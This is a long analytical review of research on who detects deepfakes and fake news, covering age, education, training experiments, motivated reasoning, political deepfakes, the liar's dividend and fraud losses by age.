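Suppose a younger person sees 10 false articles and shares 10% of them, while an older person sees 140 and shares 5%. The older person is half as likely to share any given false article but shares seven times as many. These numbers are invented, but Sultan and colleagues cite research showing that older adults visit more low-quality news sites. In the headline experiments, everyone sees the same items, which removes this difference in exposure.

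Nas and de Kleijn describe research suggesting that older adults judge headlines well at first but may come to believe false ones after seeing them repeatedly. They also mention that social circles shrink with age, which may lead people to trust whatever their remaining friends and relatives post. Most headline experiments would miss both effects because they present headlines outside their social context.

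More recent surveys in Germany and the UK found the reverse age pattern. In *Ability of detecting and willingness to share fake news*, younger respondents shared false news more often. The difference could come from the country, the period or the method. Guess and colleagues looked at what people actually posted, whereas surveys rely on people's own answers, which can be misleading. *Who shares fake news on social media?*, which covers six countries in sub-Saharan Africa, found that people shared false articles much less than they said they would. The sevenfold difference that Guess and colleagues found comes from one platform during one American election, which is too narrow a basis for a general rule about age.

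### Why age helps with headlines but not with faces

The most plausible explanation is that the two tasks need different abilities. A reader can often reject a false headline by knowing how politics or medicine works, whereas a portrait of a stranger contains nothing to check against general knowledge. Washburn and colleagues found that abilities can differ in this way among older adults, who scored higher than younger ones on tests of accumulated knowledge, such as vocabulary (116 against 108), but much lower on tests of reasoning and speed (95 against 116). Sultan and colleagues also suggest that accumulated knowledge may explain older people's success with headlines. But none of these experiments tested the same people on both headlines and synthetic faces, so the explanation remains untested.

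Devices probably explain part of the age gap in face detection. In Kim and Kim's experiment, age accounted for about 24% of the variance in accuracy among phone users but only about 4% among computer users. Cooke and colleagues, who required all participants to use a computer, also found 4%. But Kim and Kim let people choose their device, and the few older people who chose a computer may have been unusually experienced with technology. Washburn and colleagues found a large age gap without phones, so small screens cannot explain the whole gap. Randomly assigning people to phones or computers would show how much the screen matters.

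Lack of experience with AI explains less than one might expect. Washburn and colleagues cite a survey in which 39% of people aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes. But among the phone users Kim and Kim studied, self-reported exposure to AI statistically accounted for only about 5% of the relationship between age and accuracy. They measured exposure with a single question with five possible answers, which may have been too crude to capture the real effect. Cooke and colleagues found almost identical accuracy among people who were unfamiliar, somewhat familiar and highly familiar with synthetic media.

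Confidence accounted for more of the relationship between age and accuracy in Kim and Kim's data, about 17%. They suggest that uncertainty may make older people less accurate. But participants rated their confidence after the test, so finding it difficult may have made some of them less confident.

It is also unclear whether people get worse at detecting fakes as they age, or whether today's older people are worse because they grew up with different technology. These experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations because they compared people of different ages at a single time. The decline in the 40s is some evidence against a purely generational explanation, since many people of that age have used the internet for most of their lives. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same people again years later. They would also need to reuse some of the original images, so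 that changes in the generators are not mistaken for changes in people's ability.

The choice of participants could bias all of these results. Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who join online studies are probably more digitally literate than others their age. In their own data, participants from the crowdsourcing site MTurk were better at telling true from false than those from another platform, Lucid, by 0.60, a larger difference than the estimate for age. Washburn and colleagues accepted only generally healthy people and excluded those with uncorrected sight or hearing problems.

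Selection of this kind would make older people look better at both tasks than they are. It could explain some of their advantage with headlines, but it would tend to hide their disadvantage with faces, so that disadvantage may be larger in the general population. It is unlikely to explain why the two tasks give opposite results, because Cooke and colleagues also recruited online and still found that older people did worse.

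### What "older people are vulnerable" can mean

It is reasonable to say that older people are worse, on average, at detecting synthetic portraits and voices. This does not mean that they are generally gullible. They were no more biased towards answering "real" on portraits than younger people were, and they were more sceptical of headlines. Nor does it show that older people lose more money to fraud, which depends on much more than detection.

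The claim is even weaker when applied to individuals. If scores in each ten-year age group roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person in their 60s would outscore a randomly chosen person in their 20s about one time in eight on Kim and Kim's test. This would happen much more often with the weaker relationship that Cooke and colleagues found.

People in their 60s also differ greatly from one another. Their scores on a 20-item test had a standard deviation of 16.7 points, whereas chance alone would produce about 10.6. With chance removed, the spread in ability is about 13 points, compared with about 7 for people in their 20s, although part of that difference arises because many younger people scored close to the maximum. Sex may explain some of the variation among people in their 60s. Among phone users in this age group, women scored 16 points lower than men, but computer users showed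 no comparable gap, and both comparisons involve few people.

A safeguard that applied only above a certain age would therefore cover many people who detect synthetic portraits well and miss younger people who do not. It would suit false headlines even less, because the US experiments suggest that younger adults need more help with those.

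## Do education, digital literacy and training protect people?

People can't change their age, but they can study, learn how AI works or practise spotting fakes. More education seems to make little difference. Short training often helps people catch more fakes, but partly by making them more suspicious of everything. Those who start out worst may still do no better than guessing afterwards.

### Education, literacy and familiarity

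Formal education is the easiest of the three to measure, using years of schooling or highest qualification. Digital literacy is the ability to find and judge information online, and researchers often measure it by asking people to rate themselves. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, asked US adults to rate their knowledge of deepfakes and their experience with search engines, reverse image search and image generators.

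AI literacy means understanding what AI systems do and how to use them sensibly. *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* measured it with a 31-question multiple-choice test and a single self-rating. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* relied on a 12-item questionnaire in which people rate their own abilities, such as how well they can evaluate an AI product after using it for a while. People can sincerely give themselves the highest ratings and still know little, so *Designing for AI literacy* scores participants' work on a real task with a generator and treats their self-ratings as a separate measure.

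Analytic thinking is the habit of checking an answer that comes easily to mind. The usual measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In one question that Geissler and colleagues used, Mark and Adam are 28 years old in total and Mark is 20 years older than Adam. Adam is 4, but the tempting answer is 8.

Familiarity means only that someone has used AI tools, and who counts as familiar depends on the wording of the question. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, 42 of 104 participants had no experience with AI image tools, but only 14 said they did not use AI tools at all.

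None of these strongly predicts who spots synthetic images. In Geissler and colleagues' data, each step up in education (from high school to college to a graduate degree) was associated with catching 1.2 percentage points fewer fakes. The standard error was also 1.2, so there was no clear effect in either direction. In Sultan and colleagues' experiments with headlines, education also had no clear effect. Each extra point of self-rated experience with search engines was associated with catching 2.2 percentage points more fakes. Self-rated knowledge of deepfakes (−0.5) and experience with image generators (−0.3) had no clear association with catching fakes. The self-ratings overlapped so much that Geissler and colleagues warn against relying on their significance levels. These figures also count only the fakes people caught, so they don't show whether people who caught more were better at telling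 real from fake or just more inclined to call images fake.

The evidence that analytic thinking protects people is stronger, but most of it comes from studies of headlines. Somoray and colleagues list analytical thinking and cognitive ability among the traits that influence deepfake detection, but they did not pool the results into an effect size. Chow and colleagues found that intelligence did not predict success at detecting synthetic faces.

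### Five short lessons compared

Correlations like these cannot show whether teaching people would help. Geissler and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to one of five short lessons or to a control group with no lesson. The first lesson gave written hints about five kinds of error in AI images, such as merged fingers or impossible shadows. The second added an example picture to each hint. The third turned the same pictures into a game in which people had 30 seconds to click on each error. The fourth gave no hints, but had people judge ten pictures and told them whether each answer was right. The fifth explained in a paragraph how image generators work.

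Everyone then judged ten fakes and five real photographs. The table gives the results for the 1,112 people in the analysis. The d′ and c values are approximate because they come from group averages.

| Lesson | Fakes caught | Real images recognised | d′ | c | Fakes caught two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 1.28 | −0.35 | 63.5% |
| Written hints | 68.8% | 83.0% | 1.44 | −0.23 | 68.1% |
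| Hints with pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 1.49 | −0.09 | 68.4% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 1.30 | −0.24 | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 1.26 | −0.38 | 63.6% |
| Explanation of AI | 64.5% | 84.0% | 1.37 | −0.31 | 64.0% |

Of the five lessons, only the two that gave hints without a game produced a statistically significant gain in fakes caught. Explaining how generators work, the closest of the five to teaching AI literacy, added about three points, too few to distinguish from chance.

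The 13-point gain in fakes caught after hints with pictures overstates how much people learned. At first they tended to answer "real", and the lesson removed most of that bias. The change in bias alone would have raised the share of fakes caught from 61% to about 71%, while the improvement in d′, a measure of how well people tell real from fake, would alone have raised it to about 65%. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake images, overall accuracy would have risen by about 4.5 points.

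Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their test of this was inconclusive. For hints with pictures, the 98% confidence interval runs from a nine-point fall in recognising real images to a one-point rise, so the result is only weak evidence that there was no fall.

A preregistered repeat with 561 people was more encouraging. Hints with pictures raised the share of fakes caught from 68.5% to 81.1%, with almost no change on real images, and d′ rose from 1.45 to 1.84. People who played the game also caught more fakes this time (77.7%), but they recognised only 74.8% of the real images, compared with 83.3% in the control group. Their d′ was 1.43, so the game had made them more suspicious but no better at telling real images from fakes.

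Much of the benefit faded within two weeks. In the first experiment, the advantage of hints with pictures shrank from 13 points to 5 and was no longer statistically significant. In the repeat, it shrank from about 13 points to 9 and remained significant. The lesson's effect on sharing is even less certain. In the first experiment, people who had seen the pictures said they would share 6% of the fakes they had recognised, compared with 15% in the control group, but the repeat found no significant effect.

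### Skill or suspicion

Training on synthetic faces can shift people's bias much further. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) had 184 people judge 16 faces, then trained about half of them and gave the rest a coffee break before everyone judged another 16. The training taught people to inspect the ears, eyes, lower face, forehead and hair in turn, looking for flaws such as mismatched earrings.

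After training, participants caught 79% of the fakes, up from 57%, but recognised only 63% of the real faces as real, down from 78%. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′) rose only from about 0.94 to 1.15, while their response bias (c) moved from −0.30 to +0.24, from favouring "real" to favouring "fake". The group that had a coffee break instead of training barely changed. In a feed where only 1% of faces were fake, the training would have reduced the share of faces people classified correctly from about 78% to 63%.

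Training may make people suspicious of real faces too, because lessons about flaws often show only fakes. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) found that every strategy they tried improved detection of synthetic faces and made people more confident. But according to Geissler and colleagues, the training also made people more inclined to call any face synthetic, and Chen and colleagues suspected this was because it included no real faces.

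Training does not always make people more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 intelligence analysts took a 30-minute course. Their overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because the share of real photographs they recognised as real rose by 14.2 points. Before the course, they had done no better than the general public, so their professional experience with evidence had not protected them.

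Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman (2024), in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, tested a training programme called DISCERN-AI on 661 people in four preregistered experiments. Untrained participants did worse than chance on faces from StyleGAN2, while trained participants did better than chance, even when tested 20 days after a shortened version of the programme. The training takes 15 to 20 minutes and teaches people that well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces are more likely to be synthetic and memorable ones are more likely to be real, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). It made people better at telling real faces from synthetic ones, since they caught more fakes and also rejected fewer real faces.

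In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) also trained people to use their overall impression of a face instead of looking for flaws, but without telling them what each impression meant. All 45 participants improved, and their average accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have started at about 50% or lower. *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, a news release from the University of Victoria in Canada, reports a similar improvement among a new group there.

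Gains this large are easier to understand if untrained people, like many of Gauthier's participants, already notice the differences but draw the opposite conclusion from them. They then need to learn only what the differences mean, though the lesson will keep working only if the next generator produces the same differences.

### Do the gains carry over to newer generators?

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, compared five generators using 524 participants. Each person judged faces from only one generator. Some received a general lesson covering all five generators, consisting of a five-minute video and ten practice questions. Others had a shorter lesson about the generator on which they would be tested. These are the average accuracies when people judged one image at a time:

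| Generator | General lesson: before | After | Specific lesson: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

People were better at spotting GPT-5's portraits than those from the older StyleGAN2, perhaps because the GPT-5 portraits looked too perfect. But Guo and colleagues used unedited images, and a determined deceiver could choose better prompts or retouch the results.

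The general lesson barely helped with GPT-5 and made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion 3.5. A clue can fail to transfer because generators have different flaws. Guo and colleagues examined 100 images from each generator and found mismatched earrings in more than half of the StyleGAN2 portraits with earrings, but in none from GPT-5. GPT-5's images often had an overly perfect style, which none of StyleGAN2's had. Someone who has learned to check earrings may therefore find nothing wrong with a GPT-5 portrait and conclude that it is real.

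The 342 people who returned five months later showed no significant decline in accuracy. Retention was much better than Geissler and colleagues found, but without an untrained group, it is unclear how much of the original improvement came from practice with the test. Guo and colleagues also tested people only on generators covered in their lesson, so the experiment does not show whether training works on unfamiliar ones. Dawel and colleagues have yet to test this either. In Rehman and colleagues' experiment, the gain came almost entirely from StyleGAN2 faces, of which people caught 25% before training and 63% after. People already caught 89% of the faces from a newer type of generator before training, and this rose to 95% after.

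Training people to look for visible clues also stops working when there are none left. *DF26* (2026) describes a video generator whose clips people could not tell from real footage. Automatic detectors still scored between 79.5 and 83.8 on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 is perfect, so the clips contained traces that people could not see.

### Who benefits from training?

An average gain can leave the worst-off group exactly where it was. Suppose that 100 people take a test before and after one of two training programmes, and that these are the shares of fakes they catch:

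| Group | Before | After programme A | After programme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest 20 people | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Middle 60 people | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Best 20 people | 85% | 95% | 89% |
| Average | 59% | 70% | 70% |

Both programmes raise the average by 11 points, but programme A does nothing for the weakest fifth. That group accounted for about a third of all missed fakes before the training and nearly half after programme A. Reporting only the averages would make the two programmes look equally good.

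Real experiments rarely give enough detail to tell which programme they resemble. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* comes closest to doing so, because it compared super-recognisers with people of typical ability. Its five-minute lesson pointed out flaws in synthetic faces and let people practise with feedback. The test used StyleGAN3 faces, and the trained and untrained groups were different people.

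| Group | Fakes caught: untrained | Trained | d′: untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Typical ability | 31% | 51% | −0.49 | 0.07 |

(The paper prints −0.07 for the last figure, but its effect size and test statistics fit only +0.07.) The training removed both groups' lean towards "real", but d′ also rose, so people had become better at telling real from fake as well as more suspicious. The two groups' gains in d′ did not differ significantly, but people with typical ability only moved from being misled to guessing, while super-recognisers moved from guessing to doing better than chance. When people had to pick the fake from a pair, which removed the effect of bias, trained people with typical ability still got only 48% right, so similar gains can leave one group without useful protection.

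Rehman and colleagues' results also suggest that some people gain little from training. The trained group's average accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but its lowest score was 43.75% (seven faces out of 16) both before and after training. Someone could get that score by bad luck, though, and the lowest scorer may not have been the same person both times.

Geissler and colleagues tested whether each lesson helped some people more than others. Written hints appeared to help less educated people more, but the control group may partly explain this. All five lessons were compared with the same control group, in which more educated people happened to do slightly better, and this makes every lesson look more helpful to the less educated. The same pattern appeared for practice with feedback, which had no overall benefit.

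There is little evidence on older adults. Geissler and colleagues found that the game helped older participants more, by about 0.6 points per year of age, but this was one of many comparisons and only 17.5% of their sample was 55 or over. They also cite earlier work in which tailored lessons improved older adults' ability to judge misinformation. Only about 2% of the people Rehman and colleagues trained were 65 or over, and the super-recogniser experiment recruited people with typical ability only if they were aged 18 to 60.

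To find out whether training helps the people who are worst at spotting synthetic media, researchers would need to report gains separately for people with different starting scores. They would also need an untrained group with the same starting scores, because some people score low on a short test through bad luck and would do better on a second test without any training.

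## Do people believe the fakes that suit them?

Training helps only people who want to know what is real, and in politics people may want something else. Motivated belief means accepting or rejecting a claim partly because of what one wants to be true. It could explain why, in the headline experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled, people were more inclined to answer "true" when a headline fitted their politics. But this pattern could also arise without wishful thinking, because supporters of different parties start out with different beliefs, and those beliefs make different claims plausible.

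### How the same video can divide two reasonable people

Suppose that a video appears to show a senator taking a bribe. Before seeing it, Anna thought there was a 50% chance that the senator takes bribes, and Ben thought there was a 5% chance. They agree about everything else. If the senator does take bribes, there was a 10% chance that real footage would come out. Whether she does or not, there was a 2% chance that someone would circulate a fake like this one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, then gives the chance that the video is real. If p is what a person believed beforehand, and we ignore the small chance that real and fake footage both exist, it is

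$$P(\text{video is real}) = \frac{0.10\,p}{0.10\,p + 0.02}$$

| | Senator takes bribes: before | Video is real | Senator takes bribes: after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 71% | 86% |
| Ben | 5% | 20% | 24% |

Anna concluded that the video was probably real and Ben that it was probably fake, although neither wanted a particular answer. Both gave the video the same weight, multiplying their odds that the senator takes bribes by six, but the gap between their probabilities grew from 45 percentage points to 62.

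A motivated reasoner does something extra. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, models it as one more term in Bayes' rule:

$$\log(\text{odds after}) = \log(\text{odds before}) + \log(\text{strength of evidence}) + \varphi M$$

M is how much the person would prefer the claim to be true, and φ is how much weight that preference gets. For Anna and Ben, φ is 0. Carla likes the senator and initially thought there was a 10% chance that the senator takes bribes. The video should have raised her estimate to 40%, but she halves the odds because she dislikes the conclusion, and ends up at 25%. Someone who knew only Ben's and Carla's final beliefs could not tell the two apart.

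Measuring Carla's beliefs before and after the video would expose motivated reasoning only if researchers also knew how strong the evidence ought to seem to her. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the two most common experimental designs have a similar problem. In one, researchers describe the same methods as having reached either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly political source. Both changes affect more than what people want to believe. A Democrat may sincerely think Democratic sources are more reliable, for instance, in which case it makes sense for her to trust them more.

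### Experiments that separate wishes from prior beliefs

Thaler solved this by giving people messages from which a Bayesian could learn nothing about the source's honesty. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on topics such as crime, immigration and guns, giving numbers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. After each answer, they received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their number. The message came at random from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and they had to judge which. Since they considered "above" and "below" equally likely, neither message should have made the source seem more honest.

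Thaler's participants thought messages favouring their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the honest source. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, was larger among stronger partisans, and was replicated in a new sample a year later. This is good evidence that motivated belief exists.

This bias is also fairly small. If people's judgements centred on 50%, a 9-point gap means 54.5% for welcome messages and 45.5% for unwelcome ones. Suppose Anna wanted the senator to be guilty, Ben wanted her to be innocent, and both had a bias of this size. Anna would end up at 88% instead of 86%, and Ben at 21% instead of 24%. Most of their disagreement would still come from what they believed beforehand. People may care more about a particular politician than about a crime statistic, so the bias could be larger there.

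Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used more natural information and varied its order, which should make no difference to a Bayesian. Participants read about real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Some learned about a party endorsement before reading the arguments, and others afterwards. The endorsement mattered no more when it came first, although it should have if loyalty distorted how people read the arguments.

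Little and Nunnari then dropped the party information and assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. People arguing in favour were more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. The difference was about 7% among those who learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12% among those who knew it from the start. So having to argue a side did distort how people took in information, even with no party involved.

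The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because gun control stirs party loyalty, while a proposition with support in both parties may not stir much. But if Little and Nunnari are right about the effect of arguing, someone arguing online may be easier to mislead than an equally partisan person who is only scrolling.

Studies disagree on whether cleverness makes the bias worse. Sultan and colleagues found that it did, slightly. In *Bayesian or biased?*, however, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test came closer to the Bayesian answer and showed little sign of extra political bias. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that cognitive ability generally improved how well people judged news but amplified motivated judgements on some topics, apparently the more complex ones.

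### Do partisans fall for fakes about their opponents?

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports two experiments conducted in autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans. In one, participants tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Party affected their judgments of the real videos more than their judgments of the fakes, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Half of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats judged genuine footage of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president to be real. For a genuine clip of Donald Trump urging precautions against COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats.

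Lucas attributes this pattern to motivated reasoning, and he may be right. But the formula that describes Anna and Ben reproduces the Obama figures exactly if Republicans had put the chance that Obama would do such a thing at 20% and Democrats had put it at 5%. We cannot tell from the percentages alone whether the pattern comes from motivated reasoning or from different prior expectations.

Another result from the same experiment suggests that whether people believe a fake depends more on how plausible it is than on whether they want it to be true. The deepfake that people caught most often, 89% of the time, showed Trump announcing his resignation before the election. Many Democrats would presumably have been delighted by the news. Yet even if everyone who missed the fake was a Democrat, most Democrats must have rejected it. The fake that people caught least often, 21% of the time, showed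 Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan.

More recent experiments don't show partisans eagerly accepting fakes about the other side either. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with two fakes. In one, Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the Capitol rioters, and in the other, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacked immigrants. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the more than 3,000 participants found both much less believable than genuine speeches. The fakes still hurt both politicians, most of all among their own supporters.

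The politicians' ratings fell more among their own supporters than among their opponents, the reverse of what one would expect if people simply protected their own side. This is partly because opponents already rated the politicians so low that their ratings could hardly fall. The content also matters, since a fake of Pelosi praising rioters offends Democrats and gives Republicans little that they want to hear. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, and people had not come to view the riot more favorably. Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, in *Do Microtargeted Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, likewise found that a deepfake lowered their 278 participants' opinions of a politician but left opinions of his party unchanged.

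In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) showed each of 632 Americans one real or AI-generated video about a fictional housing measure, and mentioned deepfakes only afterwards. Of those who had watched a fake, 16.4% identified it and 58.7% thought it was real. Democrats, Republicans and independents identified the fakes at similar rates, between 15% and 19%. But the researchers deliberately chose an issue that would not arouse strong feelings, so this similarity is weak evidence of how viewers would respond to a fake attacking a well-known politician. They also set out to compare fakes that agreed with viewers' opinions with fakes that did not, but do not report the result.

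Older partisans may be especially likely to believe fakes that suit them. A researcher quoted in ISPR's *Why deepfake political ads are fooling older Americans* (2026) found that older adults are even more inclined than others to believe and share news that benefits their own group. He thinks AI makes false stories more vivid and so more likely to stick, but his study used written news. Thaler, however, found no sizeable demographic differences in motivated reasoning after accounting for party.

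### Does video persuade more than text?

Barari and colleagues tested this idea by placing an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary, in a news feed. It deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text. The video made people slightly more negative about Warren than the other versions, but not significantly, and it did no more harm than an ordinary attack advertisement. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, also found that people thought manipulated political videos no more credible than the same disinformation without video. An Irish experiment described in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text* had similar results.

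Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found the opposite in a study of 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. It made no difference whether the videos were made with AI or conventional editing.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes, since a video can be no more believable than text and still leave a worse impression. But Barari and colleagues measured attitudes too, so this can't fully explain the disagreement. Many Americans may also have already made up their minds about Warren, which left little for a video to change. On current evidence, video sometimes does more damage than text, but it is not reliably more believable.

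### When politicians call real evidence fake

A politician can also exploit the existence of deepfakes by claiming that genuine evidence is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested for it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some then saw no response, while others saw a made-up statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. In one version of the statement, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true these days, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

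The table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations.

| Evidence of the scandal | "Nobody can know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments pooled | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

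The effects for text are not trivial. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw either denial, it was between 32% and 34%.

Blaming opponents worked best among supporters of the politician's party (0.28), but it also worked among supporters of the other party (0.17), so people did not accept such excuses only from their own side. Among attentive participants, the difference between the two groups was not significant. Making people doubt the story was not the only way the lie worked. In one experiment, belief that the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, but earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no clear change in belief.

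Deepfakes may have given liars little they didn't already have. In the remaining experiment, a claim of misinformation earned more support than an apology (by 0.10 standard deviations), but not significantly more than a plain denial.

The weak results for video may be out of date. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments, and public awareness has presumably grown since. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) add that about half of the videos were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made the denials less convincing.

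In early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues showed 182 people in Germany genuine clips of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politicians were drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians averaged about 3.0 after the apology and between 4.1 and 4.4 after the false deepfake claim. Participants who read the false claim also rated the clips as more likely to be manipulated.

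This shows that the lie can work against video, but comparing it with an apology overstates its effect. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so some of the gap must come from the confession. Only about a sixth of the total effect (0.20 of 1.22 points) came from participants believing the clip was fake. Few of them can have felt any loyalty to a state politician in Texas or Connecticut, so people evidently don't need a political motive to give a liar the benefit of the doubt.

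### Are conspiracy-minded people better at spotting deepfakes?

Participants who agreed more strongly with conspiracy statements, such as that "secret organizations" greatly influence political decisions, did somewhat better on Nas and de Kleijn's silent celebrity clips (a correlation of 0.21, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.36). Nas and de Kleijn had predicted the opposite, because earlier research had linked conspiracy thinking to belief in fake news. The result is also surprising if false denials work by spreading doubt, since people who already doubt everything might then be expected to misjudge real footage most. Nas and de Kleijn suggest that suspicion made these participants more alert, but they did not test this.

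Suspicion could mean calling more clips fake or looking harder at each one. About two-thirds of the clips were fake, so answering "fake" more often would have raised the percentage of correct answers. But Nas and de Kleijn scored people with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of errors on both real and fake clips and is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. On average, participants caught 79% of the fakes and recognised 82% of the real clips, for a score of 0.59. Under the signal detection model, a stronger lean towards "fake" could have raised that to only about 0.60. The correlation implies a difference of about 0.05 between people one standard deviation apart in conspiracy thinking, so answering "fake" more often explains little of that difference.

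Closer attention could explain the result, and so could chance, because the sample was small. The clips also contained no claims to believe or reject. Someone could be good at noticing a swapped face and still believe a false story about a secret plot.

### Who sees political fakes, and who shares them knowingly?

Experiments show every participant the same fake, but outside the laboratory most people rarely see one. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019), Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues tracked 16,442 registered voters on Twitter. One percent of them accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sites, or roughly 400 times as much per person as everyone else. Sharing was even more concentrated, with 0.1% of the sample (about 16 people) responsible for nearly 80% of it. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the wider research in *Misunderstanding the harms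 of online misinformation* (2024) and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is generally low and concentrated in a fringe of people with strong motives to seek it out.

An average can hide how unevenly people encounter fake news. Nas and de Kleijn cite an estimate that the average American adult encountered between one and three of 156 fake news articles in the month around the 2016 election. That average is consistent with most people seeing none and a few seeing dozens. The people who saw dozens probably agreed with much of what they read, so each article may have changed their minds very little.

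It is less clear that AI-generated fakes are equally concentrated. Grinberg and colleagues identified fake news by its source website, a method that would miss a synthetic clip uploaded directly to a platform. A clip can also reach people who never look for political news.

Some people who share fakes are not fooled by them. Schiff and colleagues mention that the office of Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman, made and shared a misleadingly edited video of Joe Biden. In a 2022 survey reported by Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues in *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* (2023), 14% of American respondents said they had knowingly shared false political information. Geissler and colleagues' untrained participants were also willing to share some of the images they had recognised as fake, though perhaps as jokes or warnings.

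Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, had some participants judge each headline's accuracy before deciding whether to share it. They estimated that about half of the sharing of false headlines happened because people weren't thinking about accuracy, a third because they mistakenly believed the headline, and 16% even though they recognised it as false. Better detection could help with the sharing that came from mistaken belief. It wouldn't stop the people who already knew, although their followers might still take the fake as real.

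## Who loses money to fraud, and why is it not simply those who fail detection tests?

People who act on a scammer's fake can lose their savings, whereas people who share a political fake usually lose nothing. Older people are worse, on average, at detecting synthetic portraits and voices, and they also lose more money to fraud. But poor detection alone doesn't explain who loses the most, because losses depend heavily on how much money people have and which scams reach them, and many victims have good judgement.

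### Losses by age

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers about a million complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 of these complaints and lost $7.7 billion, 59% more than the year before.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20s | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
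| 30s | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40s | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50s | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Americans aged 60 and over make up roughly a quarter of the population and filed about a quarter of the complaints that gave an age, but they suffered 46% of the losses.

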